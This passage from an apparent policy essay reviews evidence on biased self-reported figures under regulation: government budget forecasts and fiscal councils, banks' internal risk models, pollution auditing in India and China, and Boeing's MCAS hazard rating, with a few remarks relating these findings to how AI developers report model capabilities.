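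*Fiscal Policy Rules, Budget Deficits, and Forecasting Biases* (Baldi, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller theoretical model of a government over two periods. In that model, sanctions for actual deficits reduce forecast bias, but rules that apply to forecasts have no effect on it. The model therefore supports only half of the explanation. The other half, that rules on forecasts make the bias worse, rests on the evidence from the euro countries.

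The main cases line up with this explanation reasonably well:

| Case | Figure the rule judged | Penalty in practice | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro countries over 3% | Plans as well as outturns | Mostly embarrassment | More optimistic |
| Italian towns, 2001 | Outturn | None, only a reward for complying | No measurable change |
| Italian towns, 2002–04 | Outturn, and from 2003 also the plan | Hiring ban and budget cuts | More accurate |
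| Italian towns' investment from 2005 | Outturn | Penalties under the pact | Less optimistic |

The 2001 result suggests that judging actual results is not enough to improve forecasts if failure has no consequences. From 2003, Italian towns under the pact also had to draw up forecasts in line with their annual targets, which could by itself have improved accuracy. But forecast errors had already diverged in 2002, before that requirement existed.

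Optimistic growth forecasts make the projected deficit smaller, but they do not help keep planned spending under a fixed ceiling. Governments should therefore gain less from optimism under a spending rule than under a deficit rule. Pina and Venes found that EU governments did forecast more prudently when national spending rules were in force, while balanced-budget rules had no significant effect on deficit forecasts.

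This evidence doesn't show whether it matters if governments are judged on their forecasts or their results, because other things differed too. The Italian state can punish a town of 6,000 people far more easily than the EU can punish France, so the strength of the penalties may matter more than which figure triggers them. The motives also differed. Italian mayors inflated revenue and spending forecasts together to make room for promises, and almost all of them forecast a balanced budget, while euro governments understated their deficits to appear to comply with a limit. A remedy that stopped the first practice might not stop the second. A cleaner test would compare similar governments facing equal penalties, some judged on their forecasts and others on their results, but no one seems to have found such a case.

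Penalties can also do harm if they attach to the wrong comparison. Merola and Pérez considered a sanction on governments that depart from the forecast anyone could make using public information. As the sanction increases, a government moves its published forecast away from its own figure and towards the public one. This removes political bias, but it also removes what only the government knows. In their model, the best weight to put on the public forecast is:

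variance of political bias ÷ (variance of political bias + variance of the error from lacking private information)

If political bias varies three times as much as that error, the public forecast should get a weight of three quarters. If the government knows far more than outsiders and its bias is fairly constant, the weight should be small. Outsiders could largely subtract such a bias themselves, and a heavy sanction would discard good information to remove it.

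### When forecasts become too pessimistic

A government that fears missing its target may also make its forecast too pessimistic. With a deficit of 3.4%, it has failed if it promised 3% but looks competent if it promised 3.8%. Merola and Pérez note that governments may prefer pessimistic forecasts for this reason, as a safety margin. Canada may be an example, since its government underestimated deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel and Schreger suggest that it may have wanted to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target after strengthening its budget institutions.

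Something similar may have happened in the EU. After the euro debt crisis, the EU began examining national budget plans more closely and, from 2013, gave independent bodies a role in producing or checking the forecasts. Cronin and McQuinn (2020), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, found that growth forecasts by the governments of 23 member states from 2013 to 2018 were too low by an average of 0.26 percentage points for the current year and 0.34 points for the following one. They think the extra scrutiny may have ended the earlier optimism and made the forecasts too pessimistic.

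They also found a reason to doubt this. The Commission had no incentive to mislead anyone, yet it underestimated growth by 0.36 and 0.44 points, slightly more than the governments did. The EU economy was recovering from a recession during most of those years, and both sets of forecasters relied heavily on the recent past. When a government estimated that last year's growth had been one point higher, it raised its forecast for the current year by about half a point. Forecasters who do this will tend to underestimate a recovery whether or not a rule applies to them. The Commission depended on national officials and might have copied their caution, but copying alone would not make it more pessimistic than the governments. However, the difference between the Commission's errors and the governments' is too small to be statistically reliable.

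The sample also excludes Greece, because it was in a rescue programme, and Ireland, because its recorded growth was extreme in some years. Both were among the countries with the most optimistic budget forecasts before the reforms. Cronin and McQuinn studied only growth forecasts, so their results do not show whether governments also became cautious in their deficit forecasts.

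## What have fiscal councils achieved?

Studies suggest that budget forecasts become more accurate, and probably less optimistic, after a country sets up a fiscal council, but there is little sign that deficits fall. A council's influence depends on where it gets its information, who controls its funding and whether the government has to use its figures.

### Three working models

Some councils make the official forecast themselves, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) does for both the economy and the budget. Ministers send the OBR their tax and spending plans, it estimates what these will raise or cost, and they repeat this over several rounds before budget day. In Austria and Belgium, independent institutes produce the economic forecast, and both governments must by law use it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which profiles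 the EU's councils. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau also forecasts the budget. The government may depart from the bureau's budget forecast without giving a reason, but in practice it stays fairly close, because the figures are public and serve as a reference point.

Elsewhere the finance ministry writes the forecast, and the council endorses it or refuses to. The council typically compares the ministry's draft with its own estimates and those of other forecasters, asks about the differences and publishes a verdict. A refusal doesn't necessarily change the forecast. In October 2018, Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office declined to endorse a forecast of 1.5% growth for 2019, but the government kept the figure. It cut the forecast to 1% in December, after the European Commission rejected its budget. Actual growth was well under 1%.

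A council can also leave the forecast to the ministry and comment on it afterwards, as Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council does in its yearly report. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is unusual because it makes its own full forecast for Congress, which legislators can compare with the one from the president's budget staff.

Some governments have a *comply or explain* duty to follow the council's finding or say publicly why they disagree. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, report that this duty is more common among newer councils and that experience with it has been mixed. A government can satisfy the duty with very little effort. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council says that the official response to its work in 2024 took more than two months and got no meaningful press coverage.

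Fiscal councils were rare until the financial crisis of 2008. The Netherlands founded its planning bureau in 1945 and the United States created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, but two thirds of the 39 councils that Beetsma and colleagues counted at the end of 2016 were less than ten years old. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 54 at the end of 2024. According to the OECD (2024), 29 of its member countries had one by 2021. Much of the growth followed the EU's 2013 rules on independent forecasts.

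The EU had 31 fiscal councils in late 2025, and Poland was about to open another. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) reports that five of them make the economic forecast behind the budget and 14 endorse it. The French and Finnish councils only assess it, and most councils outside the euro have had little or no part in it. Councils are less involved in the budget forecast, which shows whether a country is expected to keep its deficit under 3% of GDP. About half endorse or assess the budget forecast before parliament adopts the budget, and most of those do so without a full budget forecast of their own.

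### Do forecasts improve?

The effect of a fiscal council is hard to measure because countries don't adopt councils at random. A country with a tradition of careful budgeting may have both a council and honest forecasts, without one causing the other.

Frankel and Schreger compared European governments with and without an independent body that made its own forecast of the budget balance. No EU government at the time was legally required to use the independent forecasts, so the comparison shows whether a government forecasts differently when someone else publishes a competing forecast.

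Euro governments over the 3% limit were much less optimistic when they had an independent forecast. One year ahead, those without one were more optimistic than the baseline by about 3.9% of GDP, and those with one by about 1.0%. The baseline is a country outside the euro, under the limit and without an independent forecast. The reduction is 2.9% of GDP one year ahead and 2.6% two years ahead, enough to remove most of the extra bias.

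Frankel and Schreger warn, as they do about national budget rules, that countries which value honest forecasts may simply be more likely to have councils. The Commission's database also recorded what each body did in 2010 but not when it had started doing it, so they assumed that each forecasting body had made forecasts since its foundation. Oddly, they also found that outside the euro, governments with deficits over 3% of GDP were *more* optimistic two years ahead, by almost 5% of GDP, if they had an independent forecast. They say the reason is unclear. I suspect a few unusual budgets are responsible, which should also lower our confidence in the 2.6% figure from the same regression.

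Beetsma and colleagues partly addressed the causation problem by comparing each country before and after it had a council. This removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as a long habit of caution in Finland. They used the forecasts that 27 EU countries sent to the Commission, and looked at the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments.

They measured accuracy as well as bias. Accuracy depends on the size of the errors regardless of direction, so a council could improve it without reducing bias, or the reverse.

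With a council, forecasts of the primary balance were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP, but the margin of error easily includes zero. The evidence that forecasts became more accurate is a little stronger. The typical error shrank by about 1.1% of GDP, or two thirds of its average size, though this is significant only at the 10% level. Beetsma and colleagues found no clear effect on the optimism or accuracy of growth forecasts. They suggest that a ministry can't stray far from the growth forecasts that private and international forecasters already publish, whereas few outsiders know enough to challenge its budget forecast. They call their evidence tentative.

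In Beetsma and colleagues' data, councils seemed to reduce optimism about growth where budget rules were weak, but less so as the rules got stronger. They think a strong rule may increase the temptation to evade it through the forecast, which makes the council's job harder. But this pattern is significant only at the 10% level, and it did not appear in the budget forecasts. Frankel and Schreger's estimates point the other way, since the councils in their data made the most difference to euro governments already over the deficit limit.

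*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) has the best design so far. It uses budget projections from 55 European and Latin American countries for 1998 to 2019 and compares countries that founded councils in different years, a method called *staggered difference-in-differences*. For example, Ireland's council started work in 2011 and Malta's in 2015. If Irish forecasts improved between 2011 and 2014 while Maltese forecasts did not, Ireland's council is a plausible reason, because anything that affected both countries equally cannot explain the difference.

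Metz and colleagues found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, government revenue and government spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years. They think the delay reflects reputation, because a ministry changes its habits only after a council has scrutinised its forecasts for several years and looks likely to continue.

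This delay could explain why Beetsma and colleagues found so little. Their data ended in 2016, and about half of the councils in it founded since 2007 had opened after 2013. If budget forecasts take four years to improve, most of these councils were too young to show an effect.

There are two reasons for caution about the newer result. First, many countries founded councils just after the financial crisis, when forecast errors were unusually large and would have shrunk anyway. Comparing them with countries that had no council yet deals with this only if both groups would otherwise have recovered at the same pace. Second, the result concerns accuracy rather than optimism. If an optimistic ministry's forecasts become more accurate, it has probably become less optimistic, but the improvement may simply come from better models or better economists.

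### Better forecasts without smaller deficits

A fiscal council is supposed to show voters the true state of the budget so that they punish a government that overspends, which gives ministers a reason to keep deficits down. Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, used data from 1995 to 2020 to test whether councils actually reduce deficits and debt.

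Marcano and colleagues estimated how public finances in each country with a fiscal council would have developed without one. For Ireland, for example, this means finding a weighted mix of countries without councils whose deficits and debt moved like Ireland's before its council was set up in 2011, then comparing Ireland with that mix afterward. Some of the estimates showed an improvement in the primary balance, but most showed no significant effect on public finances, and they conclude that the evidence that councils improve public finances is not conclusive.

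Earlier studies mostly agree, according to their review. Debrun and colleagues (2013) studied 58 countries and found that councils had no statistically significant effect on budget results, although independent and transparent councils did somewhat better. Maltritz and Wüste (2015) studied 27 EU countries between 1991 and 2011 and found no effect of councils alone, but a favourable effect in countries that also had budget rules.

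These findings are consistent with the ones on forecasts, because a council can correct a measurement without changing the behaviour that the measurement was meant to restrain. A government can publish an honest forecast of a 5% deficit and then run a 5% deficit. Ministers still control taxes and spending, and voters may prefer lower taxes to a balanced budget even when they know the figures. An accurate forecast still matters a great deal if exceeding 3% triggers a procedure that the government cannot easily ignore. Otherwise, it mainly informs the public.

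### How a checker inherits the bias

A council that relies on a ministry for information can also pick up the ministry's bias. This may have happened to the European Commission. Gilbert and de Jong found that its forecasts for euro countries that expected to breach the limit were too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP.

To see why a competent forecaster would let this happen, suppose a ministry has seen good tax receipts and privately expects a deficit of 3.2% of GDP, but publishes a forecast of 2.8%. An outsider with only public data would not know about the receipts and would forecast 3.4%.

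| Weight on the ministry's figure | Outsider's forecast | Error, compared with the best estimate of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 0.2 too pessimistic |
| One third | 3.2% | None |
| Half | 3.1% | 0.1 too optimistic |
| Full | 2.8% | 0.4 too optimistic |

Giving the ministry's figure half the weight is better than ignoring it, although the resulting forecast is biased. The ideal weight is one third, but the outsider can't know this because it sees only the 0.6-point gap between the two forecasts, not how much of the gap is real news about taxes (0.2 points) and how much is shading (0.4 points).

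Outsiders also have practical reasons to stay close to the ministry's forecast. Merola and Pérez note that international organisations have few specialists for each country and usually have to explain any departure from the government's forecast. Their member governments can also see and discuss the forecasts before publication. A Commission economist who raises a country's deficit forecast from 2.8% to 3.1% can expect a difficult phone call, which leaving the figure alone would probably avoid.

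In Merola and Pérez's data, the Commission and the OECD did not forecast budget balances consistently better than governments did. The table gives the average size of the errors, in percent of GDP, for forecasts made at different times:

| Forecast made in | Governments | Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the year before | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Spring of the same year | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
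| Autumn of the same year | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The governments did worst in spring, when there is still time to correct the budget and so the most reason to hide a problem. They did best in autumn, presumably because by then they could see how much tax had come in and how much each ministry had spent.

In election years, forecasts by the Commission and the OECD were more optimistic than usual by about 0.4% of GDP, compared with 0.7% for the governments' own forecasts. Gilbert and de Jong found a larger effect on the Commission's forecasts, of almost 0.8%. Neither organisation has an obvious stake in a national election, so both pairs of researchers take this as a sign that national officials influenced the forecasts.

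I find this only moderately convincing. Governments may spend more before an election than they had announced, which would surprise even forecasters who never spoke to the ministry. A comparison with private forecasts from the same years would help separate the two explanations.

Gilbert and de Jong provide more direct evidence by comparing countries with and without a council that makes forecasts. Among euro countries that expected to breach the limit, the Commission's forecasts were too optimistic by 2.0% of GDP where no such council existed and by 0.8% where one did. We would expect this if the Commission's forecasts carry over bias from the information each country supplies, because a council supplies less biased information. The difference of 1.2 points is significant only at the 10% level, and Gilbert and de Jong warn that disciplined countries are more likely to have councils.

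Gilbert and de Jong also could not rule out that the Commission itself was a source of the bias. The same department forecasts deficits and enforces the limit, so forecasting a deficit over 3% of GDP creates a political conflict for the people who publish it. When Gilbert and de Jong left out the four largest EU countries, the estimated bias rose to about 2% of GDP. The Commission may know more about France and Germany than about smaller countries, or large countries may have less need to influence a forecast because they can get lenient treatment in other ways. More staff and better data would help a checker that depends too much on the ministry, but would do little for one that doesn't want to find a breach. Gilbert and de Jong therefore suggest giving the Commission's forecasters more resources and moving them to a separate, more technical unit.

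### Money and staff

Hungary shows how quickly a government can disable a council. Its Fiscal Council began work in 2009 with a staff of economists who made their own forecasts and estimated the cost of new laws. In 2010 it criticised the new government's budget plans, and parliament responded by withdrawing nearly all of its funding, so it lost its staff. A three-member council replaced it, made up of the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president.

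On paper the new council is among the most powerful in the world, because the 2011 constitution requires its consent before parliament can adopt a budget. But it lacks a team of analysts like the former council's. Without one, its three members probably wouldn't find a hidden deficit, and their veto is of little use if they can't tell which budgets to block.

Beetsma and colleagues suspected that councils created under outside pressure would be weaker because they may lack political support at home. Hungary's council, which dates from the time of an international rescue loan, fits this idea. However, their sample was too small to show a reliable difference between such councils and home-grown ones. They also tested whether legal independence or a protected budget made councils more effective, but could not identify any feature that mattered more than others. Advice on designing councils therefore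 rests mostly on individual cases and common sense.

Most EU fiscal councils are small. The European Commission reports a median budget of about €900,000 and a median staff of 6.5, of whom four are economists or lawyers. Spain's council has 67 staff and about €11 million, while one of Luxembourg's two councils has €100,000. Some councils cannot fill their posts, often because civil-service pay is too low to attract good economists. A team of four may be able to judge whether a growth forecast is plausible, but it can hardly rebuild a national budget from its parts. It has to start from the ministry's figures, so it risks inheriting the bias in them, as the international forecasters do.

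Few countries protect their fiscal council's funding by law. Malta links the funding to inflation, Latvia requires enough funding to pay for certain tasks, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances that the government must justify. In most other countries the government could do roughly what Hungary did, though an open attack would hurt it politically, and freezing the council's budget for five years would be less noticeable.

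### Who has to use the number

Chile removed the most important inputs to its spending rule from the government's control. Since the early 2000s, the government has set its spending according to the revenue it would collect if the economy were growing at its normal pace and copper, the country's main export, were selling at its long-run price. A finance minister who could choose the long-run price would be tempted to choose a high one during a boom, and could then spend the windfall while obeying the rule.

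Panels of independent experts supply the estimates. For copper, each expert forecasts the price separately, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. If five experts submitted prices of $3.00, $3.20, $3.30, $3.40 and $4.50 a pound, the result would be $3.30. A plain average would be $3.48, so one very optimistic expert could have raised the government's permitted spending.

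Frankel and Schreger regard Chile as a success and stress that its government is legally required to use the expert panels' figures. In their data, Chile underestimated its budget balance one year ahead by an average of 1.5% of GDP. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, mostly before the panels existed, so they can't explain all of the underestimation. The panels also decide only some of the inputs to the budget. The finance ministry still forecasts tax revenue, and in 2024 revenue fell well short of its forecast and Chile missed its budget target. The country's Autonomous Fiscal Council, founded in 2019, can comment on such forecasts but can't replace them.

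The Dutch planning bureau, CPB, has weaker formal protection than many newer councils. It belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and its independence has long depended more on custom than on law. But governments from across the political spectrum have used its forecasts for decades, and since 1986 political parties have asked it to calculate the cost of their election programmes. A party that discredited CPB would therefore also discredit the figures in its own programme.

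Governments in countries with such institutes have still been too optimistic about their budgets, but less so than the European average. In Frankel and Schreger's data, the Austrian, Belgian and Dutch governments overestimated their budget balance one year ahead by 0.1% to 0.3% of GDP, compared with 0.5% for the average European country. Three years ahead, they overestimated it by 1.1% to 1.7%, compared with an average of 2.4%. These averages don't control for the many other ways these countries differ from Greece or Portugal.

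In Britain, ministers have to commission forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but in September 2022 the government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing one. Investors sold British government bonds, the Bank of England stepped in to calm the market, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. The cuts would have worried investors even with a forecast, so we can't say how much its absence contributed. A 2024 law allows the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces very large measures without asking for one.

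A government can get around a fiscal council without interfering with its staff or forecasts, as has happened in the United States. Congress uses the CBO's estimates to apply its own budget rules, but it can choose the baseline against which the CBO compares a bill. In 2025 the Senate majority measured a large tax bill against a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The CBO published an estimate that the bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, but the Senate used the other baseline to judge whether the bill complied with its rules.

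The CBO also has limited influence on the president's forecasts, although it gives readers a better alternative. A study by Frendreis and Tatalovich (2000), which Frankel and Schreger cite, found that presidents' budget staff forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the CBO. Official US forecasts of the budget balance stayed too optimistic on average from 1986 to 2011, even though the CBO published its own throughout.

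### Appointments, access and outside review

The OECD adopted a set of principles for independent fiscal institutions in 2014. They include appointments on merit, adequate resources, a legal right to information and freedom to publish. Many European councils still fall short. The European Commission found that about half had a law forbidding them to take instructions, while another third had only a general statement of independence. Finance ministries often strongly influence who is nominated to lead the council that will judge their forecasts.

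A body's access to information doesn't always match its formal rights. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council has a legal right to information from public authorities, but it told the European Commission that internal information is sometimes hard to get and that it relies on informal contacts. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research, which makes the country's economic forecast, has only a memorandum of understanding but reports full access. The government needs the institute's forecast to write its budget, so withholding data would hurt the government too, whereas a body that only comments afterwards has less to offer in return.

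The OECD's principles also call for outside evaluation of the councils. An independent forecaster has no budget to defend, but its errors can still be mostly in one direction. For more than a decade the OBR mostly expected British productivity growth to recover further than it did, which suited the government by making future tax revenue look larger. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption from 1.3% to 1% a year.

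The OBR's forecast became accessible online shortly before the chancellor presented the budget on 26 November, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned a few days later. In that budget, the government announced that the OBR would formally assess compliance with the budget rules once a year instead of twice, while still publishing two forecasts. This should reduce the pressure to change taxes whenever a small revision pushes the forecast over a limit. It also gives a government close to the limit more time before it has to respond to bad news.

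In Austria, different bodies make forecasts and review their record. In November 2024 the Fiscal Advisory Council evaluated the forecasts of the research institute and the finance ministry for 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias in either. The institute has also commissioned reviews of its own work, most recently in 2021, but did not publish the result. Nobody from outside has yet reviewed the Fiscal Advisory Council.

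## Do companies understate risk when regulation rests on their own figures?

Evidence on companies may be a better guide to AI developers than evidence on finance ministries, because developers answer to investors rather than voters. Banks, factories and an aircraft maker have supplied figures that determined how strictly a regulator treated them. Many of them understated their risks, especially when accurate figures would have cost them more, but in some years large banks overstated theirs.

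### Loans whose estimates mattered, and loans whose estimates did not

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called *capital*, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually want to hold as little capital as they can, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. Since 2007 the international agreement Basel II has let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. The main input is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a year. A bank needs less capital if it estimates a lower probability.

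*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that adopted this system. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans, while the estimates it reported for other loans had no effect on the requirement.

| Loans from 2008 to 2012 | Estimate set the capital | Estimate had no effect |
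|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were too low in all five years where they determined capital requirements. Where they did not affect the requirements, they were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards.

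The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates that different banks made for the same firm in the same year. These should be nearly equal, because a firm that defaults on one bank normally counts as in default with all its banks. But the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected how much capital the bank needed. Correcting an error of this size would raise the capital required for each €100 of a typical unsecured loan from €5.19 to about €6. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76% more, if they had used actual default rates.

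The banks seem to have known more than they reported, since they charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer. But the higher rates also appear when two banks lend to the same firm. The firm's chance of default is the same for both banks, so the difference in those cases must come from something else, such as larger expected losses after a default or a stronger bargaining position. Behn and colleagues also had to infer the rates from company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of their sample.

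It is also unclear how the estimates became too low. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new system. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut. The problem was worse in new loans. By 2009, loans made in the year after the reform had defaulted more often than estimated, and the gap was about 0.8 percentage points wider than for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have left out unfavourable impressions that did not show up in a firm's accounts. The estimates could also have been too low without any dishonesty. If several banks make sincere estimates, the most optimistic bank will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the estimates for the loans actually made will be too low on average. However, a bank that sincerely thought a borrower unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more.

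### Banks that were short of capital

A bank close to its minimum capital gains the most from a low estimate of default risk. Behn and colleagues found that such banks reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same firm in the same year. The best-capitalised banks, with capital above 16.7% of their risk-weighted assets, instead overestimated defaults.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in large loans that several banks shared. They compared the estimates of 15 banks with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank was on average 25% below the median and another 69% above it. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's probability of default was about 0.07 points lower. The link was weaker for publicly listed borrowers, about which outsiders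 know more. Plosser and Santos did not compare the median with actual defaults, so their results show that banks with less capital were more optimistic than their peers but not whether those banks were wrong.

The two studies differ on which loans banks misreported most. Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional errors in the safest loans, and explain that a small cut to the risk estimate lowers required capital most for those loans. Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital in the riskiest loans, and explain that a bank has to cut a high estimate further to save the same amount of capital. Part of the disagreement is about units, because halving an estimate of 0.1% lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, while cutting an estimate of 5% by a tenth lowers it by 0.5 points. If self-interest can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of it. The comparison between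 banks with more and less capital is more convincing, because a different result there would have counted against self-interest.

Defaults take months or years to appear, but a bank learns its trading losses the same day. For each trading day, banks report a loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often losses exceeded the reported figure at 16 large banks in North America and Europe. If the figures were accurate, each bank would average about 0.63 such losses per quarter.

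| Period | Average excess losses per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The financial crisis was unexpected, so the high figure for 2007 to 2009 does not by itself show that banks were gaming the rules. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more excess losses than usual in the next quarter. Some of this increase might not reflect any intent to understate risk, because a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have had both falling capital and a failing model.

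Before and after the crisis, the same banks reported too much risk, since they could hardly have had so few excess losses otherwise. The rules encouraged caution because a bank with five or more excess losses in a year faces closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. Begley and colleagues found that banks with no more than three excess losses in the previous nine months averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. They argue that a bank which expects the extra scrutiny anyway has less reason to be careful. However, the second group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent excess losses may just have a bad model. The years of caution are better evidence that the rules affected what banks reported, and they fit the evidence from Italian towns that forecasts improve when a penalty depends on the outcome.

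Banks can report less risk without falsifying anything, because regulators let them choose between several methods of calculating it. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods. An AI developer has a similar choice when it decides how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities.

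Regulators may also tolerate flattering figures. When European authorities raised capital requirements in 2011, banks inflated their reported capital through accounting adjustments, without raising a matching amount from shareholders or reducing their risk. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that the practice varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

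### Auditors who work for the factories they audit

A regulator can require companies to hire an outside auditor instead of taking their own measurements. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996 for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Factories paid around 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

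*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers began with the regulator in 2009. They randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within two weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

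To see what had happened under the old rules, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the other factories. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors there reported only 7% of factories as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, as the threshold model predicts:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
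|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a reading just under the limit overstates the pollution of a clean factory and hides that of a dirty one. In this system, the errors came from auditors saving effort as well as pleasing their clients.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The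 regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it does not show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could take the money without reporting more accurately, and an auditor whom the factory can replace still has a reason to be lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change between the two years could have caused the jump.

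### Taking people out of the measurement

China went further and took local officials out of air pollution reporting. The officials worked for city governments, not companies, but their careers depended partly on the figures because the central government judged them by the number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index was no higher than 100. In 2007 the city of Chengdu had 52 days just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to an analysis by the consultant Steven Andrews reported in TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

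*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined data from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break at the cut-off in about half of the cities studied. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when a false figure would be hardest to notice. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were false, or about 208 days over the decade.

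From 2003, a city needed blue skies on at least 80% of days to qualify for a national environmental award. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 37 large cities and found that the break in the reported index at the blue-sky cut-off grew after that. The index still rose and fell with visibility and satellite measurements of haze, so it remained informative about air quality.

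A test for a break at the cut-off can only detect false readings close to it. The introduction of automatic monitors, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the data, allowed a more general test. The government installed them on different dates at 654 stations in 123 cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher. Weather cannot easily explain the jump, because the installation dates differed between cities. The new instruments might read somewhat higher for technical reasons, so falsification may not account for all of the 35%.

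### A hazard rating at Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX is the case most like an AI capability rating, because the company had to judge how dangerous a new system would be before anyone had used it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". American rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, but the lower rating let Boeing design MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set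 off.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to assume that pilots would cope. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training for the new one. The final report of the House of Representatives transportation committee (2020) describes notes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the company as part of an existing system. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

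The hazard rating and the training requirement were separate decisions, but both depended on how quickly an ordinary pilot would react. If Boeing had conceded that pilots needed practice, it would have weakened both its case for the "major" rating and its promise to Southwest.

The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. The US transportation department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of this change, but that key certification engineers and the staff who decided on training said they did not. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the authorised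 employees who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure.

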